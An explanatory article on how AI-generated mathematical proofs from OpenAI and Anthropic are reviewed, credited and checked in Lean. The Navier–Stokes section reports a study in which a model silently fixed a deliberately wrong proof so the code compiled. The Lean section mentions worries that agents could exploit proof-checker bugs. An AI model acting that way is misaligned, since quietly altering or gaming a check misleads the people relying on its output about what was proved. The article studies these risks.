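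On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released everything they still held. The manuscript is now on GitHub, along with OpenAI's papers on two related theories, quantum chromodynamics and chiral SU(5). The committee marked the new items as unassessed, listed the problems it already knew of and promised fuller assessments later.

Douglas and colleagues defended the delay in the same statement. They argued that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem the lab announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The committee thought these faults justified holding such material for a short, fixed period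 so that it can be published with an explanation of what it establishes. arXiv already holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them.

The critics mainly objected that the claim was already public. Peter Woit of Columbia University had complained on his blog in October about having only a press release to go on. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he argued that a month of secrecy had prevented anyone from challenging OpenAI's account. One of his readers compared the arrangement to arXiv posting titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported a similar complaint from mathematicians who had met in London at the end of October. They thought secrecy made needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress.

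The manuscripts support the critics on one point. OpenAI had announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of the known particles and three of the forces. After reading the SU(5) paper, Woit objected that its construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. Before the paper's release, he could only guess at this. Woit is one critic, and his opinion of the whole affair is harsh, but this objection is specific enough for others to check.

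Woit also disputes what the main theorem means. The official description of the prize problem, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties of the resulting theory. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. The committee, which included Jaffe, accepted that the construction gives Yang–Mills theory, and Witten called the result a "very important milestone". The dispute is over whether the properties that OpenAI established are enough for the prize problem, and checking that the proof is correct does not settle it.

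The case for withholding a proof during review is strongest when the lab says nothing about the result until the reviewers finish, because no untested claim is then circulating. Once a lab has announced its result, withholding the proof prevents others from correcting the claim, and readers of a public manuscript could have made the committee's two findings. Withholding the proof also achieved little after 10 November. Woit notes that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it back into readable explanations.

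Douglas and colleagues abandoned the hold for a different reason. They decided that a group that delays results should not set the policy on delays, and that physicists should first debate the policy openly, preferably through a professional society.

### Who chooses the readers

OpenAI picked the reviewers in both May and October, so it could have favoured people likely to be impressed. In May this did little harm, because the proof came out with the review and any number theorist could look for errors the nine reviewers had missed. In October outsiders could not do that, so the choice of reviewers mattered much more. Woit wrote in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that Jaffe was the only one of the five with expertise in constructing quantum theories rigorously.

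The nine mathematicians who warned in October against hand-picked readers make up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. They formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, and they work unpaid. Two members, Gowers and Wood, were also among the nine mathematicians who reviewed the unit distance proof. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

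Reviewers can protect themselves to some extent. OpenAI recruited a group to review its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about computing speed. The group included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group published an open letter stating that its involvement did not certify the result. Another member, Ryan Williams of MIT, said he had signed no confidentiality agreement and would not be paid. OpenAI had already made the proof public, so readers didn't need to rely on the group's reputation.

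An open call for readers may not attract any. Litt writes that so few people work in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, that arguably every problem in it gets too little attention. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Few people can read the proof's 1,147 pages extending that work. Levent Alpoge and Ethan Sussman had been openly posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory, but Woit described their proof for four dimensions as tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

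The people best qualified to check an AI-generated proof are often those whose own research the model has overtaken. One of the ten results OpenAI released at the start of August 2026 concerned quantum parallel repetition, the question of what happens when the players of a quantum game play many copies of it at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that he had spent a couple of years on the problem in graduate school, and described his reaction as "a complicated mix of feelings". A reader like this knows where the difficulties lie but may not want to spend months explaining a competitor's proof. The group reviewing the Exponential Time Hypothesis result asked the field how it should reward people who do this work.

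AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, recommends that if a lab releases a proof no human understands, it should fund the effort to understand it. The paper also recommends that existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money. The lab would then have less influence over its reviewers than if it hired them directly.

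### Missing credit

The ten August results came from OpenAI's Astra model and filled nearly 250 pages. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes complaints about two of them. One of these results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high-dimensional spaces. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as the model's own. He accused the company of misconduct.

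The other result settled whether every group, a basic structure in algebra, is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way. Astra produced a group that is not sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's press release had described the ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

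Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas correctly in the paper, and blamed the publicity. OpenAI reworded the press release and promised small updates to the paper. It also said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

Neither complaint casts doubt on the theorems, and only a reader who remembered the earlier paper would have noticed the missing credit. Wood had raised the problem in May, when the unit distance proof did not cite closely related earlier work. She wrote that readers usually assume a person who omits such a citation hadn't seen the work, but that a model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

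It is rarely possible to prove that a model drew on a particular paper, so AGMAI asks labs to search the literature before release and cite whoever introduced an idea first, even if the model found it independently. OpenAI took a different approach in October. Engadget reports that it will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries and has made its expert groups responsible for crediting earlier work. These experts know the literature, but they do this work after the announcement, when the public has already heard who made the discovery.

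### The proofs that failed

The unit distance proof does not show how many attempts the model needed to find the argument, though the model's written reasoning gives some evidence. Shankar used that reasoning to follow how the model tried many ideas, mostly in search of a counterexample, before settling on the right one. However, OpenAI published only an abridged version of the reasoning, and Gowers notes that each written step may have a lot of additional thinking behind it.

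The number of failures also affects how much a single reading can be trusted. Suppose a model writes convincing proofs for 100 open problems and only five are correct. A reader who catches nine out of ten flawed proofs would accept nine or ten of the 95 flawed ones along with the five correct ones, so most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A second, equally careful reader who made mistakes independently would reduce the number of flawed proofs accepted to about one. Wood suspects that it will often be easier for models to convince people that they have a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this.

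AGMAI asks labs to name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. A lab that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. OpenAI put the total token cost of the ten August results at $2,000. That figure would be more informative alongside the number of problems that Astra tried and could not solve.

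## Proofs checked by computer

Once someone has translated a proof into Lean, a step mathematicians call formalization, a computer can check it even if nobody has time to read it. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, developers at Microsoft built Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software worked as intended.

### How Lean works

A Lean file holds a formal statement of a theorem and a formal proof of it. This is a complete example:

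```
theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and states that n + n equals 2 × n for every natural number n. The second line proves it with `omega`, a program that solves problems in whole-number arithmetic. Here `omega` writes out a chain of elementary steps leading to the statement. Lean passes that chain to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against the fixed rules of Lean's logic. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, `omega` finds no proof and Lean reports an error.

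The kernel checks a chain the same way wherever it came from. It would reject a faulty chain whether it came from a bug in `omega` or from a language model guessing at a proof. Someone who distrusts AI can therefore still trust a proof that an AI wrote. The kernel is an older kind of software that follows rules literally, without a language model's guesswork, so using it to check an AI's proof is not circular.

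Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have already formalized.

### What a passing check leaves open

Lean lets a writer put `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and so does everything that relies on the missing proof. A writer can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts as true without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including assumptions in the results it relies on, so a reviewer doesn't have to search a large library by eye.

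Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. `propext` treats two statements that imply each other as equal, `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and `Quot.sound` allows it to treat related objects as the same object. A leftover `sorry` appears in a proof's list of axioms as `sorryAx`. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes a system for writing and checking proofs with language models, which rejects any proof whose list contains anything beyond those three, even if the proof compiles. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, warns of another shortcut, `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler and so increases the amount of code a reader has to trust.

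The axiom list for a Lean proof does not show assumptions built into the theorem itself. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model settled nine open conjectures, and every Lean certificate rests only on the standard axioms. The certificates for four counterexamples are essentially unconditional. Some of the others take as hypotheses geometric facts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain, so Lean has checked only that the conclusion follows if those facts hold. The paper labels these hypotheses openly.

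A formal statement can also differ from the intended theorem. Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. The proof is valid, but anyone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will think Lean has proved something false. The Yang–Mills committee found this kind of gap in OpenAI's first formal theorem, which was slightly too weak.

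Only a person who knows the subject can close this gap, but this takes much less work than reading the proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an example from quantum computing theory in which AI agents wrote all of the Lean code. The team and an author of the original paper then read the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's most basic terms, to look for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses.

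Finally, the kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike in the number of bugs discovered in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a kernel bug instead of producing a valid proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

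The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people in different languages, since they are unlikely to share the bug. Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests dozens of them. Breitner also wanted a checker that had itself been proved correct. His first design justified every step in the language of set theory and was too slow for practical use. Its successor, con-leche, has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement.

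### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people announce proofs every year and that almost all are wrong.

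Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of the company's Claude model from 6 October to 16 November 2026. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean, without a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, packed into 14 archives. The proof contains five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

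Nobody could read the code, so mathematicians and programmers began the checks described above. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so Alpöge and Claude could not have shaped it to suit their proof. The same project had used its theory of zeta and L-functions to prove Dirichlet's classical theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with faulty definitions. The statement of the hypothesis is short enough to read in pieces.

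| Part of the Lean statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | The zeta function equals zero at s |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that list |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1, where the zeta function has no ordinary value |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | The real part of s is 1/2 |

The last row is the conclusion, and the others are its conditions. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

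A reader also has to know that the 17 million lines prove this statement and not a similar one. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools, which both found an exact match. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ruled out tampering with the proof's copy of Mathlib by comparing its 8,322 files with the official ones, byte for byte.

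Sutherland published his results as they came in. His log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the five main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms. He then exported the proof from Lean as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through checkers built separately from Lean's own kernel. The checker nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three. Another, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one at a time. Five files exceeded its default limit on computing steps but passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

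Compiling a Lean file can run code, so a malicious file might interfere with the check. The export avoids this risk because it is a data file, and it also lets other people repeat the work. Sutherland estimated that the full comparison needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, and con-leche alone about 50.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model wrote the proof. His log alone would therefore leave room for doubt, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

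On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) applies four criteria: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. A blog post had set out these criteria on 12 November, before there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By the time of the statement, Lean's official kernel had also accepted the export.

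The Riemann hypothesis is proved. This claim could be wrong only if experts misread a one-sentence definition, or if several separately written checkers, one of which has itself been proved correct, all accepted the same bad step.

### What people still have to understand

The check does not show why the hypothesis is true, and at first Alpöge could not fully explain it either. In his note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He said he had left out a paper because it would have run to more than 250,000 unreadable pages, a figure he called a joke three days later. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length at about 60,000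 pages.

The note did include a sketch of the idea, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a simpler setting in which functions take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, which measures how strongly a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links.

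On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again working with Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof, 99.6% shorter than the original, and a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Both came from the same five theorems, and the shorter proof passed independent checks. Most of the original code was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed. A kernel could not have shown this because it checks only whether steps are valid.

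Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step explanation of the argument. The proof builds objects that must be divisible by a very high power but can't be large, and the conflict between these constraints produces the exponent 1/2. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley drew on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work for a six-page note on the core of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

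There are also two full-length accounts in ordinary mathematical prose, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and at the start of December no independent person had read either in full. Until someone has, mathematicians can be more confident in the theorem than in any long written explanation of it. The Clay Institute's prize also depends on publication and general acceptance.

The proof has led to a claim that does need the axiom check. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider class of zeta functions, with a Lean proof that declares three axioms of its own, each standing for a theorem from the literature. An outside check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem, because Lean would also accept a misquoted one.

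### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 as both a paper and Lean code. The theorem is that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in the rival project of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI described its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which could easily lead readers to think that Lean had checked the paper.

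Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean proof and found passages where they do not correspond. One such passage concerns a step where OpenAI has a function F on a two-dimensional surface and needs the function whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of that function using m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorems need m + 5, so they prove a weaker result.

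The difference comes from how each version sums an infinite series. Both split F into waves, and undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of roughly 1 + |k|. With m + 4 derivatives controlled, the waves' contributions shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and in two dimensions such a series has a finite sum whenever the power is above 2. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which needs one more derivative. Both methods work, and the code reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound, so the mismatch does not affect the result.

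The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, OpenAI has to bound a term involving the pressure. In the paper, the bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. In the code, it also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and it is proved with different inequalities. The paper's bound does not follow from the code's, so Lean has checked a proof of the theorem that differs at this step from the one in the paper.

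Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra about each passage, and it confirmed each discrepancy in just over three minutes. They had told the model what they suspected, so its confirmation adds little evidence. But they also quote the code, so any reader can compare it with the paper. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

They attribute the mismatches to how an AI system translates a proof. The system drafts Lean code from the written proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the code still follows the author's reasoning, so if the written proof has a mistake, the process favors replacing the faulty argument with one that works.

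They demonstrated this by giving Astra a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and that product equals −1. Astra silently substituted the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned Lean code that compiled. A user who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

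Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. A specialist can still compare one paper with one repository, as they did, though they found the work slow. Their two examples don't show how much of OpenAI's paper the code does follow, because they were looking for mismatches.

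OpenAI's theorem is established because the code proves it, but the paper still needs readers. A mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's estimates should check it by hand or use the version in the code. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since announced a stronger result, on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

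The long written accounts of the Riemann proof carry the same risk in reverse, because their writers turned correct code into prose. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating code back into English is no safer, since someone still has to check that the English gives the same argument.

### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August 2026 came with a public repository of Lean certificates. The results drew complaints about missing credit, and an outside audit reported an error in one of the written proofs. That report did not hold up, and its failure shows how a certificate, a written proof and a reviewer's reading can all differ.

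The audit covered the chapter on quantum parallel repetition. Its theorem is that if two players who share a quantum state can't always win a game, their chance of winning every copy of it shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. In an early lemma, copies are picked one at a time and the players are assumed to have won them. The selection stops when the average chance of losing a remaining copy has fallen to a chosen level, δ.

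In the first version of their audit, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki reported that OpenAI had written this condition backwards, using the chance of winning instead of the chance of losing. In their counterexample, the players always win or lose two copies together, with a 95% chance of winning, and δ is 0.1. Under the reversed condition the procedure continues, because 0.95 is above 0.1. It must then find a copy with more than a 10% chance of being lost, but neither copy has one.

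The auditors' counterexample was sound, but it refuted a statement that OpenAI had not made. OpenAI had put a bar over the symbol for winning to mean losing, and the software that the auditors used to extract text from the PDF dropped the bar. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, withdrew the objection on 25 August, and the lemma held when they proved it again from scratch.

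Lean's kernel checks only the code, not the PDF, so a theorem can be fully proved in Lean even if a line of the printed proof fails. The certificate could therefore have been valid even if the bar really had been missing from OpenAI's page. The auditors couldn't have used it to tell whether their objection was right, but looking up the same condition in the code would probably have led them to recheck the page. They now advise other reviewers to compare the typeset page, the source file and the formal code before reporting an error that depends on a single symbol.

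The certificate for this chapter passes the tests described earlier. OpenAI's list of the certificate's contents shows no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. Sienicki and Sienicki also compared the formal theorem with the one in the text and found no obvious weakening. They checked several other parts of the written argument, including whether a dangerous factor cancels when the players' state is rescaled, and found no confirmed errors. They did not rebuild the whole proof.

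By 27 August their wider project had collected 18 assessments covering all ten chapters, and no confirmed substantive error in a main result remained unresolved. They caution that the 18 documents do not necessarily represent 18 independent reviewers, and that Lean has not verified every statement in the collection. They organised the project themselves and used AI to help write and check it, so their summary is not independent. They most want specialists to examine the eighth chapter next, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, where they think several steps of the written analysis need a closer look.

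## The release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public GitHub repository, nearly all of them produced by an unreleased model. Reviewers were still arguing over the ten August results weeks after their release. Nobody could organise a careful reading of all 722 manuscripts, so mathematicians had to decide which to read and how far to trust the rest.

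### What the repository held

OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of separate discoveries is well below 722. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) warns readers not to mistake the manuscript counts for breakthroughs that outsiders have certified.

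Some of the problems are famous. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about the limits of approximating answers to hard computing problems, and an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another manuscript proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians also noticed a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, which cut the exponent measuring the work from about 2.37 to 2.25. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a ranking by which the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

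Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It promised to record every correction as a new version and keep the old versions public, so that anyone who had relied on an earlier text could see what had changed.

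In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also offered ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but the zeta theorem and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, did not. People edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read.

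OpenAI withheld the model's name, the prompts, the computing time for each problem and the list of problems the model had failed to solve. The prompts matter because OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, who advised treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. One line of the prompt did circulate, and thezvi quotes it as telling the model, even for open problems, that "the intention is that you should resolve it". But that line doesn't rule out that some prompts also contained a hint, such as whether experts now suspected a conjecture was false. Such a hint would save a mathematician a lot of time and leave no trace in the proof.

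### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Dividing 372 by 4,000 (9.3%) doesn't give the share it solved, because 372 is the number of families, not problems.

The true share could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, or lower, because some families contain partial solutions and some of the proofs may be wrong. For example, if the model solved 800 problems and OpenAI thought fewer than half of the solutions worth publishing, the success rate would be 20%. If OpenAI instead published every solution, but 100 of the families are only partial answers and 37 others have fatal errors, the model would have solved 235 problems, or about 6%.

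An exact count of solutions would still mean little unless readers knew how OpenAI chose the problems. Some of the questions were very specific or ran against what experts believed, and several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at the company would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed those problems itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 could include many questions that a model can answer easily but that no person had ever tried.

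The three-hour average has a similar weakness because it excludes failed attempts. If those took as long as the successful ones, the whole exercise took about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or about 32 hours for each published family. A mathematician estimating how long such a model would take on a problem of their own needs the 32-hour figure.

Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems its model did not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The list would show which kinds of mathematics the model fails at, and researchers could use it to test later models.

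### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three, on the geometry of eight-dimensional objects called abelian eightfolds, has a file name dated 18 September, so the error may have gone unnoticed for more than two weeks before release. None of the three had a Lean proof.

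OpenAI's checks before release missed the sign error, and accounts differ on who found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that the company withdrew the papers after experts spotted a significant mistake. Retraction Watch links to a notice in the repository's revision history, where OpenAI attributes the withdrawal to the sign error. The first two accounts could both be right, since outsiders may have spotted the sign error while the audit found other faults.

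OpenAI revised 14 other faulty manuscripts at the same time, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Within about a day, it had withdrawn or changed 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That is a minimum for the share with faults, because few people had read the manuscripts by then and more faults could be found. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up. The Conversation later reported that OpenAI had corrected further papers whose conclusions had failed.

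Specialists who tried to read the release found the work slow. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof.

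It is unclear whether Buzzard meant one of the seven or one of the thirty. If 42% of manuscripts have Lean proofs, a random group of seven would include at most one with a Lean proof about 13% of the time, so one in seven could be chance. One in thirty would be too few to be chance. It would mean that the Lean proofs are concentrated in other fields, and that a number theorist should expect far fewer than 42% of manuscripts in the field to have them.

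Readers also disagreed about the writing. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at gave better credit to other people's work.

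Readers who are short of time cannot rely on another AI model to check a manuscript. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a check, it dismissed at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". A model's opinion is no reason to accept or reject a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Three strong AI systems found nothing wrong with an early draft in twelve rounds of checking, but OSVerify, a system built to referee papers, then found an error that affected three places.

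OSVerify also checked eleven OpenAI preprints and found a serious mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and all the main conclusions held after revision. At least one of the preprints, on unit distances, concerns a result that OpenAI announced in May, so the eleven aren't a sample of the October release. The findings still suggest that OpenAI's internal review misses mistakes even in its most prominent papers, and that most of those mistakes can be fixed.

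Some of the October results have since received much stronger support. OpenAI's theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 is certainly true, because it follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November. OpenAI's own argument could still contain a gap, and anyone who wants to reuse the method would have to read it. Andreas Maier reported in November that outside researchers had reproved the faster matrix multiplication method themselves.

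### The Advisory Group's recommendations

A week before the release, on 29 September, the nine mathematicians of AGMAI published their advice to labs on such releases. They first asked labs not to test advanced problems on private models at all, then wrote the rest for labs that would do so anyway.

AGMAI says that a mathematician who understands a paper should post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the paper, the lab should release the result as soon as possible and take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand it, without directing that work itself. The table lists what AGMAI asked for and what OpenAI did in October.

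| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Posed about 4,000 to an unreleased model and defended the practice | No |
| Search the literature and cite whoever had an idea first | Promised better citations in later releases | Partly |
| Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Released raw research data, some of it unreadable to experts | Mostly not |
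| Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with a record of changes, and kept looking for an outside host | Partly |
| Avoid using the results as marketing | Presented the release as help for mathematicians, which critics doubt | Disputed |
| For each result, give the model's name, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost | Gave ten reasoning summaries and an average computing time | Mostly not |
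| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which ones have Lean proofs | Included Lean proofs for about 42% of main results and promised more | Partly |
| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem, how the lab chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted | Partly |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, and let existing non-profits allocate the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |

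OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice. Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse*, replied that it had "completely ignored" the recommendations. That is an overstatement, since the company did publish the number of problems attempted, Lean proofs and a record of changes. Engadget overstated AGMAI's role when it described the group as having confirmed the breakthroughs. AGMAI had not endorsed the results, and it left the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed its advice. Woit also criticized the group for leaving that judgment to others, arguing that its nine members were in the best position to make it.

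OpenAI had only a week to act on the advice, and could not have rewritten 722 papers well in that time. It has less excuse for not publishing the prompts. If one short prompt produced nearly every paper, OpenAI could have published it in minutes, and outsiders could have used it to test that claim once the model came out.

AGMAI also asked labs for files linking each part of a written paper to its Lean counterpart. Such links would have made it much easier to find mismatches like those between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code.

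Moving the manuscripts to an independent repository may be difficult. A letter on Woit's blog recommends Hexagon, a new archive that accepts AI-generated mathematics. Hexagon requires contributors to believe in good faith that the work is correct and to have made an honest effort to cite earlier research. OpenAI could say it meets these requirements for many of its manuscripts, but it has warned that some of those without Lean proofs may be wrong.

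### Checking a sample

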